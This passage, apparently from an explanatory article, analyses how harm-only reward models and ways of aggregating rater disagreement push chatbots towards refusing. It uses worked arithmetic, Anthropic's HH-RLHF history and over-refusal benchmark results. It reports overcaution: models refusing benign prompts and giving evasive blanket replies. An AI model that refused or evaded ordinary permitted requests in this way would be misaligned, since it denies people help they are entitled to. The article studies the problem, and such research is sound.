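# Reward models that predict rater disagreement about harm, and their effect on refusals

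## How does a single harm score come to favour refusing?

A reward model takes a request and a response and gives the response a score for how good it is. Developers of AI chatbots train reward models on people's judgments, then use the scores to shape how the chatbot behaves. Some of those judgments are about helpfulness and others are about harm, such as whether a response gives dangerous instructions or abuses someone. The harmlessness reward is the part of the score that reflects how safe people judge a response to be.

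People often disagree about harm. One person may read a question about how lock-picking works as a hobbyist's curiosity, while another sees preparation for burglary. Most reward models still give a point estimate, a single score that doesn't show how much judgments vary. Researchers have built alternatives that predict the full spread of judgments or the judgment of a particular person. These alternatives attract interest partly because some chatbots over-refuse, meaning they refuse requests that are acceptable to answer. Whether the extra information would reduce or increase over-refusal depends on how training with a single score produces refusals.

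### From people's choices to a trained chatbot

A harm score is learned from preference data. Raters, the people who label or compare model responses, read a conversation, see two possible next responses and pick one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected one such dataset, HH-RLHF. For the helpfulness half, raters asked a model for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic largely let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When its researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed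 with the raters only about 63% of the time.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons in which the chance that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

A score difference of 0 corresponds to an even split among raters, and a difference of 1 to about 73% preferring *a*. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of −log *P*(chosen ≻ rejected) over all comparisons. A comparison adds a lot to the loss when the reward model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. With only two responses and plenty of data, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the log-odds of the vote, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer the first.

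Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot (the "policy", in the jargon) to write responses that score highly. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

Here the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Response selection, an alternative that takes less computation, leaves the policy unchanged. The chatbot drafts several responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

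### Ten raters, one answer and one refusal

For example, ten raters might judge two responses to a request that people disagree about, a direct answer and a polite refusal. Three raters call the answer harmful and seven do not, while none call the refusal harmful. If each "harmful" verdict counts as −1 and each "not harmful" verdict counts as 0, the answer's average score is −0.3 and the refusal's is 0.

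A harm-only score favours refusing because a refusal gets the best possible score, zero. An answer can at best tie, and only if no rater objects. If even one rater in a thousand objects, the refusal scores better. The score doesn't count what the person who asked loses by getting no answer.

Pairwise comparisons on harm alone have the same defect. Suppose three of ten raters judge answering more harmful than refusing, and the other seven see no difference. If those seven choose at random, refusing gets 6.5 of the ten votes on average. The result is more lopsided if the dataset discards near-ties. HH-RLHF kept only comparisons in which the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference. That rule would remove the seven indifferent raters' votes, leaving three votes for refusing and none for answering.

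In two studies, reward models trained on harm alone failed to identify the more helpful response. Bai and colleagues found that such models did much worse than chance at picking the response that raters had called more helpful, so they tended to prefer the less helpful one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, repeated the test on the same dataset with a different model and got 49.5% accuracy, which is about chance. The results differ on how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but the harm scores did not reward helpfulness in either study.

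Developers therefore combine harm with helpfulness. Suppose the answer has a helpfulness value of 0.5 and the refusal 0, and the developer multiplies harm by a weight *w*. The answer's total is 0.5 − 0.3*w*, which is higher than the refusal's only if *w* is below 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The value 0.5 is arbitrary, but in other cases the threshold is still helpfulness divided by the share of raters who object. For a given weight, doubling a response's helpfulness doubles the share of raters who can object before refusing scores higher.

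All of this assumes that the developer averages the verdicts, but two other rules are also fairly common. Under a majority rule, the developer records the answer as harmful only if more than half the raters say it is, and under an any-objection rule, if at least one does.

| Rule | Recorded harm score of the answer | Answering wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.3 | *w* < 1.67 |
| Majority | 0 | always |
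| Any objection | −1 | *w* < 0.5 |

At a harm weight of 1, the mean and the majority rule lead to an answer and the any-objection rule leads to a refusal, even though all three use the same verdicts from the same ten people. The majority rule can also be stricter than the mean, because it ignores the minority's verdicts whichever side the minority is on. If six raters objected instead of three, the majority rule would record −1 and permit an answer only below *w* = 0.5, whereas the mean would permit one up to 0.83. The any-objection rule grows stricter as the developer hires more raters. If each rater independently has a 5% chance of objecting to an innocuous answer, a panel of ten flags it 40% of the time and a panel of a hundred flags it 99% of the time.

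### How training turns a narrow margin into a fixed habit

A small difference in reward need not stay small in behaviour. Let *q* be the probability that the trained policy refuses, *q*₀ the probability that it refused before training, and Δ the margin by which the refusal outscores the answer. With two possible responses, training maximises *q*Δ minus β times the divergence between *q* and *q*₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives

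$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Training on a single harm score can turn a narrow majority for refusing into near-constant refusal. Suppose 55% of raters prefer refusing. The Bradley–Terry margin is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.05 and even starting odds, the log-odds of refusing rise from 0 to 4, and the policy refuses about 98% of the time.

The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. In the HH-RLHF work, the penalty coefficient was 0.001, so a margin of 0.20 would add 200 to the log-odds of refusing, which is effectively total refusal. Bai and colleagues remark that a penalty this small probably had little influence on most of the run and may have been unnecessary, so the length of training presumably limited the policy more than the penalty did. Choosing the best of several responses also amplifies small differences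 in score. At one stage, Anthropic gathered data from a system that most often drafted 16 responses and kept the best. If half of all drafts are refusals and refusals score even slightly higher, the system returns an answer only when all 16 drafts are answers, about once in 65,000 requests.

Sharpening can make a chatbot's behaviour far more lopsided than the opinions behind it, but it amplifies whichever response already has the advantage, not refusals in particular. If 55% of raters prefer the answer, the same arithmetic reduces refusals to 2%. If the ten raters are asked which response they prefer overall, and the seven who see no harm choose the answer, refusals almost disappear.

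A refusal tilt, a systematic advantage for refusing over answering, must therefore come from somewhere else. It can come from the labels, if the instructions lead raters to favour refusals or the dataset discards the votes of people who saw no problem. It can also come from how votes are combined, as with the any-objection rule, which counts a response as harmful if any rater objects. The harm scale also creates a tilt when it gives every refusal the best possible score and does not penalise withholding help.

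A developer may want some bias towards refusing, because helping someone build a weapon is a far worse mistake than disappointing a chemistry student. Bai and colleagues also suggest that penalising bad behaviour more strongly than the raw score does may be a better way to improve a model's worst outputs. This reasoning supports the bias for requests whose worst case is grave, but not for requests where the three objectors dislike the tone.

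### Bradley–Terry training as a voting rule

With two responses the reward model follows the vote. With more than two it can depart from the vote, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out exactly how. Their subject is what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees. The rater's identity is the plainest example. A reward model that gives one score per response has to merge the hidden differences somehow, and they proved that Bradley–Terry training merges them by Borda count, a method known from the theory of elections. The Borda count of a response is the average share of raters who prefer it to each response in the pool:

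$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

In this formula, 𝒜 is the pool of responses and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, with ties counting as half. The theorem is that the trained reward model scores *a* above *b* exactly when BC(*a*) is greater than BC(*b*). It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to assign any score to any response.

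For example, the ten raters might also be given two rambling, off-topic replies to rank. The seven who see no harm in the answer rank it first, then the refusal, then the off-topic replies, because a clear refusal wastes no time. The three who object to the answer rank the refusal first, then the off-topic replies, which are useless but harmless, and the answer last. All ten raters rank the two off-topic replies equally.

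| Response | Share preferring it to the answer | …to the refusal | …to each off-topic reply | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Each off-topic reply | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.325 |

The reward model ranks the refusal above the answer even though 70% of raters prefer the answer. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations for this pool gives the refusal a margin of about 0.27, which amounts to predicting that 57% of raters prefer refusing, rather than the actual 30%. With β = 0.05 and even starting odds, a policy trained on that margin would refuse more than 99% of the time. Removing the off-topic replies from the pool puts the answer ahead again, by 0.6 to 0.4.

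The theorem establishes that a reward model's ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses raters happened to compare. If the pool is full of poor responses that a bland refusal beats easily, the refusal's score rises for reasons unrelated to the answer it displaces. This does not prove that Bradley–Terry training favours refusals, because if the answer and refusal swap roles in the example, the Borda count ranks an answer above a refusal that seven raters prefer.

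The Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives the minority of information they badly need. The same problem can distort harm scores in either direction, since a rater who foresees a serious injury counts the same as one who finds a phrase distasteful. Siththaranjan and colleagues are wary of giving stronger preferences more weight, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

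They do show that the Bradley–Terry ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Harm judgments are unlikely to meet that condition. In the ten-rater example, opinions of the answer vary but opinions of the refusal do not. Another of their theorems shows that comparisons alone, however many, do not always contain enough information to recover average utility, so a better algorithm cannot always solve the problem.

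### What Anthropic reported in 2022

Bai and colleagues report that at one stage of Anthropic's early HH-RLHF project, many of their trained models gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to training that had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts. To learn this, a model only needs to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to help.

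Anthropic also blamed the way it had collected the labels. Raters in the harmlessness half had picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation then continued from that response. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, almost no good replies to bad requests, such as ones that explain the problem and try to talk the person out of it. This left the reward model little to learn from at the top of the scale, where flat refusals already scored. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which resembles lowering *w* in the ten-rater example.

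Eight months later the company went further. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced a method in which a language model, guided by a short list of written principles, supplies the harmlessness labels in place of human raters. They attribute the evasiveness of the earlier assistant to raters who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. The cause they consider likely is the instruction. Raters who had to judge harm and nothing else produced a large amount of data in favour of evasion. (A footnote adds that asking for the more harmful response, rather than the more harmless one, may also have contributed.)

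For the evaluations in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic changed its instructions to raters, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Under these instructions, the older kind of model, still trained with a reward model built on the old labels, received lower harmlessness scores in the later stages of training. The paper's explanation is that the model was becoming increasingly evasive and raters now marked it down for this. The paper reports that the model trained with the new method was virtually never evasive.

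This evidence about labels is suggestive but incomplete. Anthropic did not retrain the old system on labels collected under the new instruction, which would have isolated the effect, and it had switched to a different supplier of raters in the meantime. It also hedges its causal claims with "likely" and "we suspect". Still, the account is consistent with how the scoring works, since refusals get the top score when raters are asked only about harm, and a tie-break in favour of engagement removes some of that advantage.

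### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look dangerous but are safe to answer. A typical example is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Two collections of these prompts are common in the literature. XSTest contains 250 prompts written by people across 18 topics. OR-Bench contains about 80,000 prompts that a language model wrote across ten topics, and researchers often use its harder subset of 1,319 prompts, OR-Bench-Hard.

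Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *FalseReject* that the older collections had become too easy, and built a harder one. One language model writes prompts that seem harmful, another tries to tell whether they are, and a prompt is kept only if at least one model from a test pool refuses it. Human annotators then checked the test set of about 1,100 prompts. Of 29 models, several of the best known, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with fewer than half of these benign prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%.

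Those models are now old. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six newer models on the same prompt collections in August 2026, running each prompt once. A response counted as a refusal only when two judge models from other companies both labelled it as one.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
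| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Over-refusal has nearly disappeared on XSTest but clearly persists on the harder sets. The FalseReject figures overstate how often an ordinary user would be refused, because its prompts were chosen for having been refused by some model. The table also omits refusals by a separate classifier that Anthropic runs, which can stop a request before or while Opus 5 responds. This classifier blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so it accounts for about three quarters of Opus 5's apparent over-refusal on that benchmark. Changing a reward model would not affect those blocks.

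Rates vary even more between subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the trials in the benign tier. That tier has only 12 prompts with five trials each, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% of trials across all tiers, and a gap that wide can't be noise. Medicine is at the other extreme. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found explicit refusals in 0.44% of GPT-4o's responses and in 0.06% or fewer of the other three models' responses. It counted a reply as a refusal only if it declined outright and gave no substantive information.

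These measurements show that over-refusal persists in places, but not that reward models cause it, since system instructions or other stages of training could produce the same behaviour. One comparison in Jordan's data is relevant to disagreement about harm. PHTest, another collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, labels its prompts as benign or controversial, and all six models refused the controversial ones more often. Opus 5 refused 1.5% of the benign prompts and 3.0% of the controversial ones, compared with 5.7% and 20.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 2.3% and 10.2% for GPT-5 mini. Some of those extra refusals may be right, because people disagree about whether the controversial prompts are acceptable to answer.

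## Why do raters disagree about harm?

If three raters in ten call an answer harmful, they may have different reasons. One may have misread the task, another may have taken a vague guideline more strictly than everyone else did, and the third may have understood everything and think the answer does harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) calls these causes operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. The labels don't distinguish between them, so a reward model that learns to predict a 30% objection rate will predict the same rate whether the raters objected by mistake or for good reason.

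### Mistakes, vague guidelines and values

When disagreement comes from mistakes, the remedy is better training and quality control. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports interviews with people who run labelling projects, who tended to blame honest mistakes, such as those caused by fatigue or by judging a text by its keywords instead of reading it. Developers can remove these mistakes without losing information about harm.

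Raters can disagree about harm because the guidelines are vague. A ban on "offensive language", for instance, leaves open whether a teaching text may quote it, so two raters with the same values can give opposite labels. Adding a sentence to the guideline to cover this case should get them to agree.

Raters with different values may disagree even when they are careful and the guideline is clear. One may still think, for example, that a frank account of how cults recruit does more harm than good. How a developer should treat this disagreement depends on why it hired raters. If it has already decided where the line is and wants people to apply it, the dissenting label is unhelpful, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends clearer instructions for subjective tasks too. If it wants to learn what people consider harmful, the disagreement is worth preserving in the reward model, because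 overruling the dissenter discards the information the developer wanted. Oesterling and colleagues address this second case when they call for deliberation about how to accommodate different views.

Disagreement caused by vague instructions is hard to separate from disagreement about values, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is an instruction that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which nobody can clarify without choosing whose idea of freedom to use.

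Sometimes the guideline is clear but the item lacks the information needed to label it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* calls this impossibility and separates it from ambiguity, because rewording the instructions won't help. Harm labels are especially prone to it, since the harm in a request often depends on what an unseen user means to do. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) studied such requests, using prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, that its classifiers gave a 35–65% probability of being harmful. Raters wrote down what they thought the user wanted and then labelled the prompt. When several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement on whether it was safe or harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The new labels matched the dataset's original ones on only 72% of prompts. Raters can't determine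 a stranger's intent by being more careful, but a chatbot can sometimes find out by asking.

Managers often misjudge why raters disagree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites earlier research in which managers treated low agreement as error and rejected many raters' work without paying them. This is unfair and does not fix a vague guideline.

### DICES: 350 conversations and 123 raters

Most datasets have too few raters per item, typically three to five, to study disagreement properly. With so few, many disputed responses get unanimous ratings. If 30% of people would object to a response, three randomly chosen raters will all call it safe 34% of the time, and five will do so 17% of the time.

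Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 raters in the US to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For this part of the dataset, called DICES-350, the raters answered yes, no or unsure on 16 safety criteria covering direct harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. With the remaining 104, the standard error on a 30% objection rate is about 4.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a real minority from a couple of stray votes.

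The recruiters aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Aroyo and colleagues use these categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Trust and safety experts also gave each conversation a "gold" label. In-house experts rated more than 40% of the conversations benign, with the rest split evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme.

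In this data, which group of raters agreed with each other most depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most by two others, one of which is the share of a group choosing its most popular answer.

### Inferring a rater's rules from labels

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often misreport how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels that rater has already given. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

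The method starts with a list of concepts that a text may contain. For one version, GPT-4o extracted safety-relevant phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses, and near-duplicates were then merged to leave 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "evasion techniques". The version for DICES uses 54 concepts, including descriptions of what each side does, such as "model: asking follow-up questions". A language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation. The marks are meant to record only what is present and leave the judgment of harm to the rater.

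The next step is to find the simplest combination of concepts that reproduces one rater's labels. One variant is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j c_j)}}, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if concept *j* appears and 0 otherwise, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight this rater seems to give it, and *b* is a baseline. The baseline comes out negative, so a text with none of the concepts counts as safe. The other variant is a list of rules, each requiring one or more concepts. A text counts as unsafe if it contains every concept that any one rule requires. In both variants, a concept can push a verdict towards unsafe but never towards safe.

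Every rater's model uses the same concepts, so a researcher can compare two raters by listing the rules that only one of them follows. Oesterling and colleagues tested this on two artificial raters, both made with GPT-4o, instructing one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The comparison identified this difference using only their labels.

Accuracy on human labels depends heavily on the dataset. The two variants reproduced 90% and 91% of the original human labels for BeaverTails' drugs and weapons material, but only 76% and 77% of those for WildGuardMix. These are each dataset's final labels, not one person's. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% is for language models acting as raters, and the paper reports no accuracy for individual DICES raters. Fitting rules over 54 concepts to one person's 350 labels is much harder, so the rules inferred for those raters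 are best treated as leads to check against the conversations.

### Follow-up questions that raters called harmful

Oesterling and colleagues compared each DICES rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels, and found three recurring differences.

Some raters misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, but they marked conversations unsafe when the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had responded safely. Some of these errors may come from raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, because Oesterling and colleagues describe their data as 43,050 ratings, the number you get if all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations.

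Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, apparently because they saw not objecting as acceptance. Others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which can invite the user to continue. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute both differences to policy ambiguity, because the guidelines don't specify whether deflecting is good enough or how to treat a question. Values may also be involved, since a rater could read a clear rule and still dislike friendly questions to someone who has just said something hateful.

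The objection to follow-up questions matters a great deal for over-refusal, because asking what the person needs is one of the main alternatives to refusing an unclear request. If enough raters mark these questions as harmful, a reward model will learn to penalize them too, leaving refusal as the only response it doesn't penalize. A guideline stating that clarifying questions are acceptable would probably help more than a more sophisticated model of the objections.

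Correcting the misunderstanding would not have the same benefit. A rater who condemns the whole conversation marks down a refusal as readily as an answer, and so adds nothing to the gap between them. In the ten-rater example, the answer scores 0.3 lower than the refusal because three people object only to the answer. If one of the three had misread the task and objected to both, the gap would be 0.2. Retraining that person would improve the labels, but it would also widen the gap to 0.3 and so favour refusing more.

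Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority verdict within demographic groups. Millennials tended to object when a user claimed the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded kindly and then changed the subject, while older raters more often accepted this. College-educated raters objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough. The rule behind the tea example includes the chatbot refusing to answer, which poorly describes a reply that offers advice, so the automatic concept labels may be unreliable.

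Most groups had rules that flagged some conversations the overall majority had called safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding such rules from under-represented groups to the majority's, so the combined model catches whatever any group considers harmful. This applies the any-objection rule to groups instead of individuals. Because their rules can only count against a text's safety, adding more can never reduce the number of flagged responses. The combined model therefore can't reflect the view of a minority that finds the majority too strict.

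### PluriHarms and the limits of demographics

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that focuses on the requests people argue about, which DICES did not do despite its many raters. The researchers had a language model rewrite thousands of seed prompts at 11 levels of harm, from 0 (completely benign) to 1 (unmistakably harmful). They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, deliberately taking most from the middle of the range. One of the 150 is a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

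One hundred US raters scored all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant would give a helpful and accurate response. Li and colleagues fixed the ends of the scale with a question about the weather in Seattle and one about trafficking children, and raters were to use their own values in between. This makes vague policy wording a less likely cause of disagreement than in DICES, although people may still use the numbers differently. Li and colleagues excluded eight participants who failed attention checks.

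Disagreement was greatest at intended harm levels of 0.4 to 0.8. Some of this is because the 0-to-100 rating scale limits how far ratings can spread when the average is near either end. The standard deviation can't exceed about 27 points if the average is 92, but it can reach 50 if the average is 50. This limit is the same for averages of 30 and 70, so it doesn't explain why disagreement is skewed towards the harmful end. People seem to agree more readily that a mildly odd question is fine than that a fairly alarming one is not.

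Li and colleagues then found that features of the prompt, such as the kind of harmful action involved and the values at stake, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings, while traits of the rater explained only 2.3%. Rater traits explained 6.9% when the analysis allowed them to interact, so that education, for example, could matter more for people with certain moral outlooks. These traits included psychological measures of empathy, moral views and personal values, so demographics alone could hardly explain more.

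These shares are small in practical terms. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, knowing the prompt's features would reduce the typical error to 25.6 points, but knowing the rater's traits would reduce it only to 29.6, or to 29.0 with the interactions.

Li and colleagues object that the design limits how much of the variation rater traits can explain, because most of it comes from differences between prompts, which facts about raters can't explain. The objection is fair, but demographic traits would still explain little of the remaining variance. If differences between prompts accounted for 40% of the variance, traits would explain about 4% of the rest, or 11% with interactions. A separate model that included prompt features, traits and interactions between the two explained about 30% of the total variance, barely more than prompt features did alone.

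Some traits reliably affected ratings. Raters who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Race had no significant effect by itself but slightly changed the weight raters gave to harm to children. Under the same 30-point assumption, that effect is about one point.

A reward model that is given only a rater's age, sex and politics has little information for predicting that person's harm judgments, since even a real group difference can be nearly useless for predicting what one member thinks. Oesterling and colleagues likewise warn against using their group findings to predict individuals. Recruiting a demographically balanced panel is worthwhile because it guards against leaving a group out, but it doesn't ensure that the panel contains the full range of opinion.

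Raters' values may also differ in ways that demographic forms don't record. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts to their professional frameworks and norms rather than their demographics. Li and colleagues found that language models predicted a rater's judgments better when shown some of that rater's earlier ones.

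### Inconsistent raters and the case for removing noise

Another part of the unexplained variation comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't express a settled opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of people scoring chatbot responses, one rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater scored a request to sabotage a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the paper treats as equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs is very few, and only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but the raters had all passed the attention checks.

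It is tempting to conclude that removing this noise would reduce refusals. Careless raters object to harmless answers, the argument goes, and without them those answers would score better. The arithmetic is less favourable. Suppose each rater has a probability ε of giving the opposite of their real verdict. If *p*<sub>answer</sub> and *p*<sub>refusal</sub> are the shares who really object to each response, the gap between the recorded shares is

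$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,(p_{\text{answer}} - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

If 10% of the ratings of both answers and refusals are wrong, a real gap of 5 percentage points between their objection rates shrinks to 4. Removing the errors restores the gap, which slightly favours refusing. Removing them favours answering only if raters mistakenly object to answers more often than to refusals. That is plausible, because a polite refusal is hard to mistake for something dangerous, but a developer would have to check.

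The errors may not be random in direction either. Ghafouri and colleagues divided PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency measure and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average. Across individuals, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Discarding the less consistent half would therefore raise the average rating, by about 6.6 points if the halves are equal. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings would treat answering as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found no rater traits that developers could use to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

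Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. In simulations with panels of five, drawing raters only from the consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to combine these two counts, which together make up 18.7% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't give the direction of the flips, but consistent raters score prompts higher, so most of the 17 probably went from safe to harmful.

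Those verdicts may not be better, because a careful rater can score as inconsistent on this measure. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a rater's scores varied across all the prompts on one harm theme, rather than across repeated ratings of the same prompt, and divided that by the variation expected in a random selection of the rater's scores. But Li and colleagues had designed the prompts to range from benign to harmful, so a discerning rater's scores should vary within a theme. A rater who gives 90 to every self-harm question and 20 to every privacy question scores as perfectly consistent, while one who gives 10 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 90 to a request for methods looks erratic. Filtering on this measure could therefore keep the raters who judge by topic and discard those who read the request, and judging by topic is roughly the habit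 that makes chatbots refuse harmless questions.

The link between consistency and strictness is therefore uncertain, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. A developer could test the link by showing raters some of the same prompts twice, weeks apart, and checking whether those who repeat their verdicts are also stricter.

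## How does a reward model learn a spread instead of a score?

Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose Borda-count theorem explains how a single score merges different opinions, also proposed a way to avoid merging them. Distributional preference learning uses the same data as an ordinary reward model, one choice per comparison, but the model gives each response a range of possible scores, with a probability for each. They intend the range to show how the response's value changes with the hidden context, for instance from one rater to another.

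### Distributional preference learning

The method has two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs two numbers for each response *a*, the mean μ(*a*) and the standard deviation σ(*a*) of a bell curve. To predict a comparison, the method treats the two scores as independent draws, one from each response's curve. The difference between two such draws also follows a bell curve, so the chance that *a* beats *b* is

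$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The loss is −log of this probability for the response that the rater chose.

Suppose an answer has a mean of 1 and a refusal has a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that the answer wins 76% of the time. If answers like this win only 60% of their comparisons with such refusals, the average loss is 0.74. Raising the answer's standard deviation to 2 lowers the prediction to 60% and the loss to 0.67. Training therefore tends to widen a distribution when choices are less predictable than the gap between the means implies. But narrowing that gap to 0.17, with both standard deviations unchanged, would lower the loss just as much. Comparisons with other responses are needed to tell which adjustment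 fits better.

The categorical version drops the bell curve. The developer fixes *n* evenly spaced scores, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and the model outputs a probability for each. The loss when a rater chooses *a* over *b* is

$$-\log \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,P_a(u_i)\,P_b(u_j)$$

where *P<sub>a</sub>*(*u<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability that response *a* has the score *u<sub>i</sub>*, and the sum covers every pairing of a score for *a* with a score for *b*. The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if *a*'s score is the higher one, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if it is lower. In the ten-rater example, the answer has probability 0.3 on a score of −1 and 0.7 on a score of 0, while the refusal has all its probability on 0. The formula gives the answer a 35% chance of winning. This matches the earlier count of 6.5 votes in ten for refusing.

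A categorical model can represent raters split into two camps, which a bell curve can't. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which compares predicted distributions with repeated human ratings, finds that disagreement often forms clusters or opposite poles instead of small fluctuations around an average. If 30% of raters give a harm score of 1 and the rest give 0, the bell curve with the same mean and variance puts 26% of its probability below 0, where there are no scores.

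Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried their method on an artificial problem with a known solution. Options ran from 0 to 1, and an option's value equaled its position up to 0.8. Above 0.8, the value was either zero or twice the position, with equal probability. The model correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

### Measuring hidden context with *r*²

For language models, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on both halves of HH-RLHF together, without indicating whether a rater had judged helpfulness or harm. They wanted to know whether the predicted distributions would reveal this hidden context.

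Their measure is *r*², the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}$$

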